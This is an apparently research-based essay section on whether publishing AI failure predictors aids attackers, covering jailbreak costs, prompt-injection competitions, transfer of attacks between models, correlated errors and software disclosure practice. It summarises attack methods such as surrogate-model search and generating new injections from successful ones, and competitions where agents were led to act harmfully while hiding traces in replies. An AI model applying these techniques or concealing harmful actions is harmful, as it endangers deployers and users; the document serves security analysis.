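A predictor that cuts the number of attempts an attacker needs from 100 to 20 hardly helps if attempts are nearly free and nobody is watching, because a script could send all 100 in minutes. It helps more when each attempt costs money, when the service limits how many messages a user can send, or when a failed attempt can get the user banned.

Suppose each failed message in the worked example carries a 2% chance of a permanent ban. If s is the chance that a message works, the fraudster's chance of succeeding before a ban is

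s / (s + 0.02 × (1 − s))

The predictor raises this from 34% to 72% before the repair, but only from 20% to 22% after it. Monitoring therefore makes the predictor more valuable to the fraudster, even though it also helps the shop stop him.

The cost of finding a jailbreak varies widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its July test, reports that a Grok 4.5 jailbreak for cyberattacks cost only $24 to find. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimates that an attacker using the same toolkit would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find a jailbreak that works across a whole field of misuse, if one exists at all. A predictor that cut the search to a fifth would save about $19 on a $24 search and $11,200 on a $14,000 one. No known predictor offers that saving for jailbreaks of these models.

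FAR.AI's figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert's knowledge increased the number of these broad jailbreaks about tenfold, so a skilled attacker may already have much of what a predictor could offer. Besides spending money, an attacker who tries several models may create enough activity for security staff to notice, as FAR.AI points out.

Safeguards are also taking longer to break. The time testers at Britain's AI Security Institute needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the technology news site UKTN (2025). The UK government says every system they tested still had some weakness.

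Public competitions give some idea of how many attempts a successful attack takes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports about 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, or about 29 attempts per success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or about 31 per success. These averages don't show how many attempts a first success takes, because participants could adapt an attack that had already worked.

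In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 participants tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, 159 against a detector that reads a model's activations, and 506 against an AI judge. A few very persistent teams probably raised these averages, since the counts varied widely.

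Failed attempts carried no penalty in the competition, and participants received feedback on each one. In a real company, hundreds of suspicious emails to the same assistant might lead someone to block the sender, so a way to avoid most of those attempts would help an attacker much more there than in the competition. After the organisers strengthened the defences for a second round, no team beat the full combination protecting GPT-4o mini.

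Abdelnabi and colleagues released the attacks along with most of the defences, and acknowledged a "clear dual-use risk". They also had a language model write 500 new attacks based on patterns in the successful ones. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4 mini and ten against GPT-5.2. This shows that attack records can help someone produce new attacks. The researchers didn't test another 500 written without those patterns, so the results don't show how much search the records save.

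An attacker can also avoid bans and message limits by searching on a model he runs on his own computer. He can make as many attempts as his computer can run, but they help him only if an input that works on his model also works on the shop's assistant.

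## Whether failure information transfers between systems

A fraudster who uses his own model to search for attacks depends on transfer, the degree to which an attack, a defence or a prediction made for one system holds for another. In the worked example, one message in 100 gets an undeserved refund from the shop's assistant. If one in four of the messages that fool his own model also fools the assistant, he needs about four attempts instead of 100. With a 2% risk of a ban after each failure, his chance of succeeding before a ban rises from 34% to 94%. If only one in 100 also fools the assistant, he gains nothing from the search. A transfer rate therefore shows an attacker's advantage only when compared with the success rate of inputs chosen at random.

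### Discovery in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered transfer in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. They took a picture that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here x is the picture as a list of pixel values, r is the change to those values, f is the network and l is the wrong label. The changes were often too small to see. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples.

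Szegedy and colleagues tested pictures altered to fool one network on other networks that also read handwritten digits. Pictures that always fooled the larger of two small networks also fooled the smaller one 20% of the time. In the other direction, the rate was 7%. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network, so random damage doesn't explain the result. Across all the pairs of models they reported, the transfer rate ranged from 2% to 87%.

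A stand-in model is more useful when the attacker also gets feedback from the target. In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) used one image classifier to guide a search for pictures that would fool another. Against one common network, the median search took six attempts and 99.9% of searches succeeded. When the search could follow only the stand-in's best guess at each step, 59% succeeded. Against another target, this restricted search succeeded 38% of the time with one stand-in and 80% with four. However, the targets reported a score for every category, which gives an attacker much more information than an assistant's yes or no to a refund request.

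### Why attacks transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found that failures transferred considerably between networks trained on separate halves of the digit collection. Learning from the same training examples therefore can't be the only reason networks share flaws, although both halves came from the same source and contained similar patterns.

Models may also rely on the same patterns in the input, called features. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports the argument that classifiers relying on weak features will share the adversarial examples that exploit them. For example, if the assistants at two shops both tend to approve any request that mentions a gift, the same trick will work on both.

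Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, studied decision boundaries, the borders between inputs that a model puts in one category and inputs it puts in another. An attack moves an input across the border. If another model's border is nearby, the same move will probably cross that one too. Roughly, an attack transfers when

size of the change > m + g

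where m is the distance to the first model's border and g is the gap between the two borders. For two digit-reading networks, m averaged 1.64 and g averaged 0.32, so a change of about 2 was typically enough, and the attacks used changes of up to 5. Training the target on adversarial examples widened the gap only to 0.63.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted the independent ways to fool a network. They found an average of 44 per picture for one network, of which 25 also fooled a second. For a pair of convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, the averages were 15 and 2. Transfer is common but not inevitable. The team built a version of the digit task on which attacks didn't transfer between two simple kinds of model, even though both were easy to attack directly.

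Whether an attack transfers also depends on how vulnerable the target already is and how complex the stand-in model is, according to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018). The target's vulnerability matters a great deal for language models too.

### Jailbreaks on language models

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that attacks built on open language models also worked on closed commercial ones. In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that images made to jailbreak one vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, transferred poorly to others. The models in both studies are now old, but their differing results raised the question of what makes a jailbreak transfer.

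Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer between models, using 20 open models from three families. They combined 33 known jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from every model. An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest.

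To compare two models, the researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model, which are the prompts that the model represents most similarly internally. The models' similarity is the number of neighbour pairs found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. For example, if two models share 50 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

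A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more alike. No very similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The role of strength fits the idea that failure boundaries differ between models, because an attack that barely works on the stand-in model has little margin to cover that difference.

Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training one on another's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to 59. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model worked better on the model it imitated, even though the imitating model had not been trained on the other's answers to harmful requests.

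This matters for archives such as OpenEval, which holds an average of about 24,000 responses per model. Someone could train a closer stand-in for a commercial model on its published answers, without sending the commercial model any suspicious requests. This is an inference, since the experiment used fairly small, open models, and answers to test questions may be worse training material.

### The agent competitions

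The attacks in the experiment by Angell and colleagues came from a fixed list, whereas people invented their own in two public competitions. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held the first in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models. The models played agents in 44 simulated settings, for example as a clerk with access to medical records.

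The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per forbidden behaviour, they caused 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attempts, they caused nearly all of them on most models. This was also true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't used in the competition.

Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same company tended to have similar weaknesses. Some attacks needed very little adaptation. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on models from two other companies.

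The organisers planned to release the test cases but keep the benchmark as a private leaderboard, which they would update after later competitions. They wanted it private because developers might otherwise tune their models to the known attacks, and attackers might use them. Their paper does print shortened examples of attacks that worked.

Gray Swan held a follow-up in late 2025, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on the late 2025 round, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all the scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models, including the models they had originally worked on. The table shows how often attacks that had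 succeeded on one model worked on others.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Failure information transfers mostly from robust models to less robust ones. This limits what an attacker can learn from an open model on his own computer, because the open models in the competition were among the less robust. It also means that failure records from the most robust model need the most careful handling, since they may describe weaknesses that nearly every other model has.

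The figures for Opus 4.5 come from only 44 attacks. Participants could also develop an attack on a model that was easy to attack and then adapt it to a harder one, which would look like transfer from the harder model to the easier one. The organisers acknowledge that this may have inflated the transfer rates.

They also used their transfer results to decide what to publish. They released the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. They gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the British and US government institutes everything. The paper describes the most reusable templates only in general terms, to prevent misuse.

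This filter is a practical but imperfect way to release attack data without exposing the leading products. The organisers ran each attack only once per model, and many previously successful attacks failed when retried on the same model. Some of the 95 might therefore work on a closed model at a second attempt, or on a model released later.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

None of this shows that ordinary errors transfer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results:

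| | 71 models, 14,042 questions | 349 models, 12,032 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Actual agreement | 60% | 42% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Kim and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

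Faults in the tests may explain part of this pattern. If an official answer is wrong, two strong models that both give the correct answer will count as making the same mistake. This explanation is an inference, and it could not easily account for agreement as high as 60%.

The records can also reveal connections between products. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An attacker who saw such a match could guess that failures of one product would also occur in the other, and an auditor could use it to warn customers of both.

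To reuse one model's failures against another, an attacker needs to know how many of them the two models share. How often the models give the same answer when both are wrong doesn't measure this. Suppose two refund assistants, which can only approve or decline, are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 messages, but only ten of those messages are the same. With only two possible decisions, they must give the same wrong answer on all ten, so their agreement when both are wrong is 100%. Yet 90% of the failures on a list made from one assistant wouldn't work on the other.

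Models can often agree on wrong answers even when they rarely all fail on the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

Shared errors still weaken the common defence of asking several models and taking the majority answer. In the Colombian test, the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

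Forecasting gives a more direct measure of shared failure, because the size of each error is known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The models' correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers may have been in their training data.

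Harmful side effects seem to transfer as well. Chen and colleagues used an automated search to find harmless-looking prompts that led GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 to add something dangerous to its answer. On five other models, these prompts had a similar effect roughly 30% to 46% of the time. Because the search looked for prompts that cause this problem, the rates don't show how often ordinary users would run into it.

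### Systems the publisher never tested

A published predictor could help attackers against systems that its creators never studied. The competitions provide good evidence that attacks can transfer between systems. Some predictions can too, as Huang and colleagues and Raina and Gales found when they applied predictors to models outside the training data.

A predictor for a very robust model may therefore matter to many companies, and a researcher who warns only that model's developer could leave the others exposed. A predictor for a weak model is probably less informative about the strongest models, judging by the attacks on Qwen. Both inferences come from attacks, so they may not hold for a predictor of exam errors.

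A deployer's choices also limit how well failure information transfers. A model's jailbreak rate depends heavily on its system prompt, so two companies using the same model could need different predictors.

### After an update

A predictor may also go out of date when a developer changes the model, because updates can change which attacks work. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell on newer ones, most clearly within the same family. Larger models could still be more susceptible to complicated attacks, because they were better at following the instructions.

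The late 2025 competition shows a similar improvement. The collected attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because some of the attacks were developed against it and none against Gemini 3 Pro. But the organisers took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on it again, the others must have succeeded about 36% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly harder to attack, but about one in six of the old attacks still worked on it.

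Updates don't always make a model safer. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the response harmful. The table shows success rates for the two types of attack used on all three models.

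| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Repeated search with feedback | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive request | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Requests about software exploits, both types | 21.9% | 0% | 0% |

These are successes on single requests, unlike the much broader jailbreaks that FAR.AI looked for and didn't find in Fable 5. The attacks on Fable 5.1 also came from a newer attacking model, which may have raised the success rates. Franco therefore treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size. A stronger attacker can't explain all the changes, because success on child-safety requests under repeated search fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1.

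Fable 5's weaknesses would have been a poor guide to those of its successor, Fable 5.1. In Fable 5, misinformation was a weak area and persuasion was a minor threat. In Fable 5.1, one-step persuasion became nearly as effective as repeated search, and the weakest area was psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attacks succeeded. Predictions based on Fable 5 would still have been correct for software exploits, which neither model helped with in these tests.

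These studies measured attacks, not a predictor's accuracy before and after an update. The closest direct evidence comes from Uesato and colleagues, whose predictor learned from earlier versions of a simulated robot and still quickly found falls in the final version. A language model's developer can change far more between versions, and users may not notice. Helm and colleagues warn that their results depend on particular versions of commercial models, some of which the providers have since withdrawn.

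A general account of a retired model's weaknesses, even one with no working attacks, may also describe its successor, since models from the same company often share errors and vulnerabilities. In the first competition, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar weaknesses. The results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are evidence against this pattern. Waiting to publish until a model retires therefore seems to reduce the risk by an amount that varies between models, and nobody can know that amount without testing the successor.

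An outdated predictor can remain useful to an attacker after it has become a poor defence. In the worked example, 50 of the 1,000 flagged messages caused failures. If an update left the total at 100 failures but only 20 of them were among the flagged messages, the fraudster would need about 50 attempts instead of 20, still fewer than the 100 needed without the predictor. If the shop sends flagged messages to its staff, it would miss 80 failures instead of 50. However, the shop can retrain its predictor on the assistant's latest results, which the fraudster can't do unless the shop publishes them too.

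## What software vulnerability disclosure shows about speed

The fourth premise of the argument for withholding is that attackers act on published material before defenders repair the flaw. No known study has tested this for failure predictors, but researchers have been collecting evidence on ordinary software for more than twenty years.

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone bypass a program's security, and a patch is an update that removes it. The vendor is the company or volunteer group that maintains the program. A zero-day attack uses a flaw before the public knows about it.

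### Disclosure and its deadlines

Suppose a researcher finds that a shop's payment software lets any visitor read other customers' orders. Under full disclosure, she publishes the details at once, whether or not a patch exists. Under non-disclosure, she keeps them to herself. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the vendor first and the public once the flaw is patched or a deadline passes, and the time in between is called the embargo.

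Full disclosure informs the vendor and potential attackers at the same time. Non-disclosure leaves the flaw in place for the next person who finds it. Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before it is published, and the publication deadline discourages the vendor from delaying.

CERT/CC, a US centre that passes vulnerability reports from researchers to vendors, has used a 45-day deadline since CERT/CC (2000) announced it. After 45 days it publishes the vulnerability even if no patch exists. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, this deadline is already tough for a large organisation, and a shorter one wouldn't realistically help. Waiting indefinitely for a patch wouldn't work either, because in the centre's experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible route to publication often feel they must publish the details themselves to force a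 fix.

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, sets its own disclosure deadline. AI developers, whose models now find flaws in other people's software, also set their own. The table draws on the CERT/CC policy, Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

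| Organisation | Usual deadline | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for flaws reported from January 2027, 30 days if serious and 45 if not | 7 days |
| OpenAI | None | May publish without the vendor's consent |

CERT/CC allows more time when a fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Project Zero has made only five exceptions in 12 years.

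### Whether reporting flaws helps at all

A disclosure deadline makes sense only if telling the vendor is better than telling nobody. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that telling the vendor is usually better.

He compared two cases. If a researcher reports a flaw, the patch and the announcement appear together, and attackers learn about the flaw from them. Many users install patches late, so there are break-ins, which cost C_pub in total. If the researcher stays silent, nothing happens unless somebody else finds the flaw. An attacker who finds it can use it privately for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before it becomes public and costs C_pub anyway. With p_r as the chance of rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

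p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the public phase costs $100,000 and the private phase costs $25,000, disclosure costs $100,000 for certain. Silence costs $125,000 if someone else rediscovers the flaw, which has probability p_r. Disclosure therefore has the lower expected cost only if p_r is above 80%. Rescorla also assumed that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker, which makes disclosure look better than it is.

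To estimate p_r, he looked at how fast people find flaws in a given release of a program. If they were using up a limited supply of flaws, the rate should fall as the release ages. His data couldn't rule out a constant rate, which would mean the supply is so large that two people are unlikely to find the same flaw.

Others disagreed. A critic on a mailing list said that in his experience people do tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found that the supply of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD was shrinking. A later analysis with more data also found a decline, but it began later and was slower than he had predicted.

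The evidence on rediscovery has changed direction. In 2017 the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day flaws and found that different groups rarely discovered the same one, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that rediscovery was becoming more common as AI models improved, because different models increasingly turn up the same bugs. The company gave no figures, but if it is right, p_r is rising and Rescorla's own formula increasingly favours disclosure.

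His C_pub is also high because thousands of separate owners have to install a software patch, which may not be true of fixes to AI systems. The shop, for example, could start sending a whole class of messages to its staff in one evening. If it did so before attackers learned of the flaw, disclosure to the shop would do almost no harm, and even a small chance of rediscovery would justify it. This is an inference, and it supports telling the operator rather than everyone.

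### Attacks before and after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks directly using 14 honeypots, which are computers that exist only to attract attacks. The honeypots had no legitimate users, so attacks were easier to tell from normal traffic. The researchers picked 328 known flaws at random and counted attempts to use each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

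The table shows how the daily number of attacks on one honeypot changed when a flaw moved between being secret, published (public but unpatched) and patched. The first results column compares changes over time between groups. The second comes from a regression that gives each flaw its own baseline.

| Change | Simple comparison | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret flaw | +0.74 | +0.11 |
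| Patching a published flaw | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Patching a secret flaw | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods link publication to more attacks, but they give opposite results for the effect of patching a published flaw. A third model, which also accounts for the time since each event, estimates a fall of about 31 attacks per day after patching. This is hard to believe because the raw averages were all below one attack per day.

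The study is reasonable evidence that publication can attract attacks, but even the 0.74 is not a dependable estimate of the effect's size. It averages eight comparisons between successive periods. The first three were 2.58, 1.66 and 1.87, each with a standard error of about 2, while the other five averaged slightly below zero. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few heavily attacked ones could account for most of the effect. Honeypots also can't record attacks aimed at a particular company.

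One finding was that attackers learn from patches too. When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after 40 days on average. When a patch was available, it came after 16 days, probably because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed.

Another study compared full disclosure with more limited disclosure. According to a Temple University course summary, full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the target systems, but left the total volume of attacks unchanged. The attacks were concentrated in a shorter, more intense period earlier in the flaw's life. A defender who can respond quickly might accept that trade, but one who needs months would suffer from it.

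Publicity also affects vendors. Rescorla found no good data showing that embarrassment makes them produce safer software. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study that shares two authors with the honeypot study. It found that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, and sooner still when CERT/CC made the disclosure. Another study they cite found that vendors lost market value when a flaw became public. This evidence is better support for Peter Swire's argument that disclosure prompts repair than anything available for AI systems, but it concerns how fast vendors fix known flaws, and they could still keep producing new ones.

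### What secrecy cost

Honeypots can't show how long attackers use a flaw before anyone else notices. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras investigated this retrospectively in a 2012 study, described in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013). They started with flaws that were already public and identified malicious files that used them. They then searched for those files in the download records of 11 million real computers running Symantec's security software. If somebody had downloaded one of the files before the flaw became public, the flaw had been used in a zero-day attack.

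They found 18 such flaws, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. The true figure would be higher for flaws whose attacks began before the records did. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers, but attacks using the other three infected thousands or even millions of internet users. Conficker, a malicious program that used one of those three, infected about 370,000 machines and went undetected for more than two months.

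After disclosure, the number of malicious files using these flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 new variants a day. Bilge and Dumitras report that attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. Of all the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers went on to use, 42% were attacked within 30 days of disclosure.

People on either side of the disclosure debate could cite this study, because a few attackers had most of a year to exploit the flaws in secret, and many more could exploit them after publication. The study doesn't show whether secrecy or publication did more harm, because it counts files rather than victims. Attackers often repackage one attack as many files, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase. Attackers were also exploiting all 18 flaws before disclosure, so the study is a poor guide to what happens when a researcher discloses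 a flaw that no attacker has found.

### How quickly attackers act now

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Of the flaws it added in the first half of 2025, attackers had exploited 32.1% on or before the day of disclosure, up from 23.6% in 2024. When an attack came before disclosure, the attacker didn't need the disclosure, and publication mainly informed defenders. The figures therefore don't prove that disclosure is getting more dangerous, though people often cite them as proof.

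Attackers can now learn more from patches than they used to. Project Zero used to give vendors 90 days to write a patch and users up to 30 more to install it before publishing the details. It dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models let attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the written details gave users a false sense of secrecy. She calls a delay of zero between patch and attack "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", which is the team's working assumption rather than a measurement.

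For a failure predictor, the equivalent of a patch would be a visible change in how an AI system behaves. If the shop's assistant started sending every product exchange to a human, a fraudster could guess that it had been handling exchanges badly. It would be too late to exploit that weakness at this shop, but he could try at another shop whose assistant runs on the same model.

### A public forecast of attacks

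*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) estimates that attackers exploit about 15% of disclosed flaws, and that the share is falling for recent ones. Companies can't patch every flaw at once, so they want to know which ones attackers will choose.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the closest thing in ordinary security to a published failure predictor. For each publicly listed software flaw, it estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, runs EPSS and publishes updated scores daily, free of charge. The model is trained on records of past attacks, and its inputs include the flaw's age, the vendor and whether code for exploiting the flaw is already public.

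In a 2023 comparison, FIRST checked how well EPSS identified the flaws that attackers used over the following month. Many companies had been patching every flaw with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. Out of every 10,000 flaws, attackers used 277. The severity rule required patching 5,740 flaws and covered about 227 of those 277. Patching only flaws with an EPSS score of at least 10% reduced the number to patch to 270 and covered about 176. A company using EPSS this way would patch about a twentieth as many flaws and still cover most of the exploited ones, but it would miss about 100.

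Security teams use EPSS scores to decide what to patch first, and many commercial scanning tools display them. Attackers can also download the scores without revealing how they use them, but no known study shows that they choose flaws this way. They may have little reason to, since EPSS learns from what attackers are already doing and a high score mostly reflects what other attackers know. A low score could be more useful to them, because companies are likely to leave that flaw unpatched. This strategy is similar to the fraudster's strategy of sending only messages that the shop's staff won't read, and it is equally untested.

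EPSS has been public for years without any known rise in attacks because of it, but this is weak evidence that publishing failure predictors would be safe. EPSS ranks flaws that are already on a public list, often with a patch available, and a company that sees a high score usually knows what to install. A failure predictor can point to an unlisted input that causes a failure the developer doesn't know how to fix. It also forecasts what the system will do, rather than what attackers will do. A closer analogue would be a public model that scanned a company's code and ranked the places most likely to contain unknown flaws.

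### Embargoes when AI finds the flaws

AI tools that find flaws in code are now common, and they are putting pressure on embargoes. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, wrote to a security mailing list about a flood of reports from people searching his projects' code with language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

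He also worried about leaks. Maintainers use the same AI services to write patches and advisories, and he believed that the companies behind these services train on users' text, so a secret flaw might reach other users. He asked how long this would take but had no measurement. Walton (2026) replied the following month in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, passing on Anthropic's suggestions for using AI in defence, such as removing duplicate reports and drafting patches. Walton added that a project doing this needs very thorough tests, since people may not check the AI's work closely.

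Whether an embargo still makes sense depends mostly on the chance that an attacker will independently find the same flaw before the embargo ends. To use invented rates, if that chance is 6% per year, it comes to about 1.5% over a 90-day embargo and 0.5% over a 30-day one. If it is 6% per week, those figures rise to 55% and 23%. A deadline that made sense in 2017 could therefore be reckless now.

A shorter deadline helps only if the vendor also works faster. If a vendor needs 60 days to write a patch, a 30-day deadline would leave its users exposed for 30 days after the flaw became public. Vendors raised this with Project Zero, which is why it is shortening its deadline in steps. They also warned that they might put bugs with a deadline ahead of worse bugs without one, or give up on deadlines they couldn't meet.

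The volume of reports makes it harder to act quickly. Silvanovich writes that her team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. In November, Anthropic still hadn't published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, despite its own 90-day limit. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. It says it will agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports, and will include a patch where it can.

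Some people doubt that shorter deadlines are the answer. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed shouldn't override a process that depends on people and trust. The US government has set up a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the handling of flaws that AI finds. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises for the programme were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide which flaws to repair first.

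Hurried repairs can also do damage. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported on a week of outages at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. But organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on such patching. A rushed safeguard on an AI system could cause similar problems, like the defences that made models refuse many harmless requests.

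### Announcing a weakness without describing it

A researcher can also say that a flaw exists and withhold the details. Project Zero has done this since Willis (2025) announced a trial. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor, the product and the date of the report. Willis wanted these notices to help with flaws in components such as chips and their drivers, where a patch protects nobody until the companies that build the component into their products pass it on. Those companies know from the early notice to expect a patch.

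In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave far fewer details about a much more serious problem. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name any algorithm. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long the embargo has lasted. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

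The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. They want everyone to move to those standards sooner, and now plan to move themselves in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They say this is urgent because other laboratories could find the same weaknesses. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, which is some evidence for that, although they don't say in the statement whether they found the same weaknesses.

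Saying so little had a drawback, because people who couldn't see the findings had to guess how bad they were. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets by the time the companies spoke. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was real, so the public didn't have to rely on the companies' word alone. The secrecy was also incomplete. The announcement itself revealed that there was something to find, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Each exclusion of that kind narrows the search for anyone trying to repeat the work.

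Still, defenders can act on this announcement because a replacement is ready, and they can adopt it without knowing what is wrong with the old system. The shop would be in a worse position. If a researcher told it only that its assistant had a serious weakness, it could take the assistant offline or carry on as before, but it wouldn't know which messages to pass to its staff.

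## How flaws in AI systems are reported and repaired

Flaws in AI systems may be harder to report and repair than flaws in ordinary software, where the finder can usually work out whom to tell and the vendor can usually write a patch. Some AI developers don't accept reports of jailbreaks through their disclosure programmes, and those that do may have no quick way to remove the weakness.

### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

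An AI model can't be repaired by changing faulty lines of code, as ordinary software can. If a shop's AI assistant counts the return period for exchanges from the wrong date, nobody can open the model and correct the date. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine what it is for.

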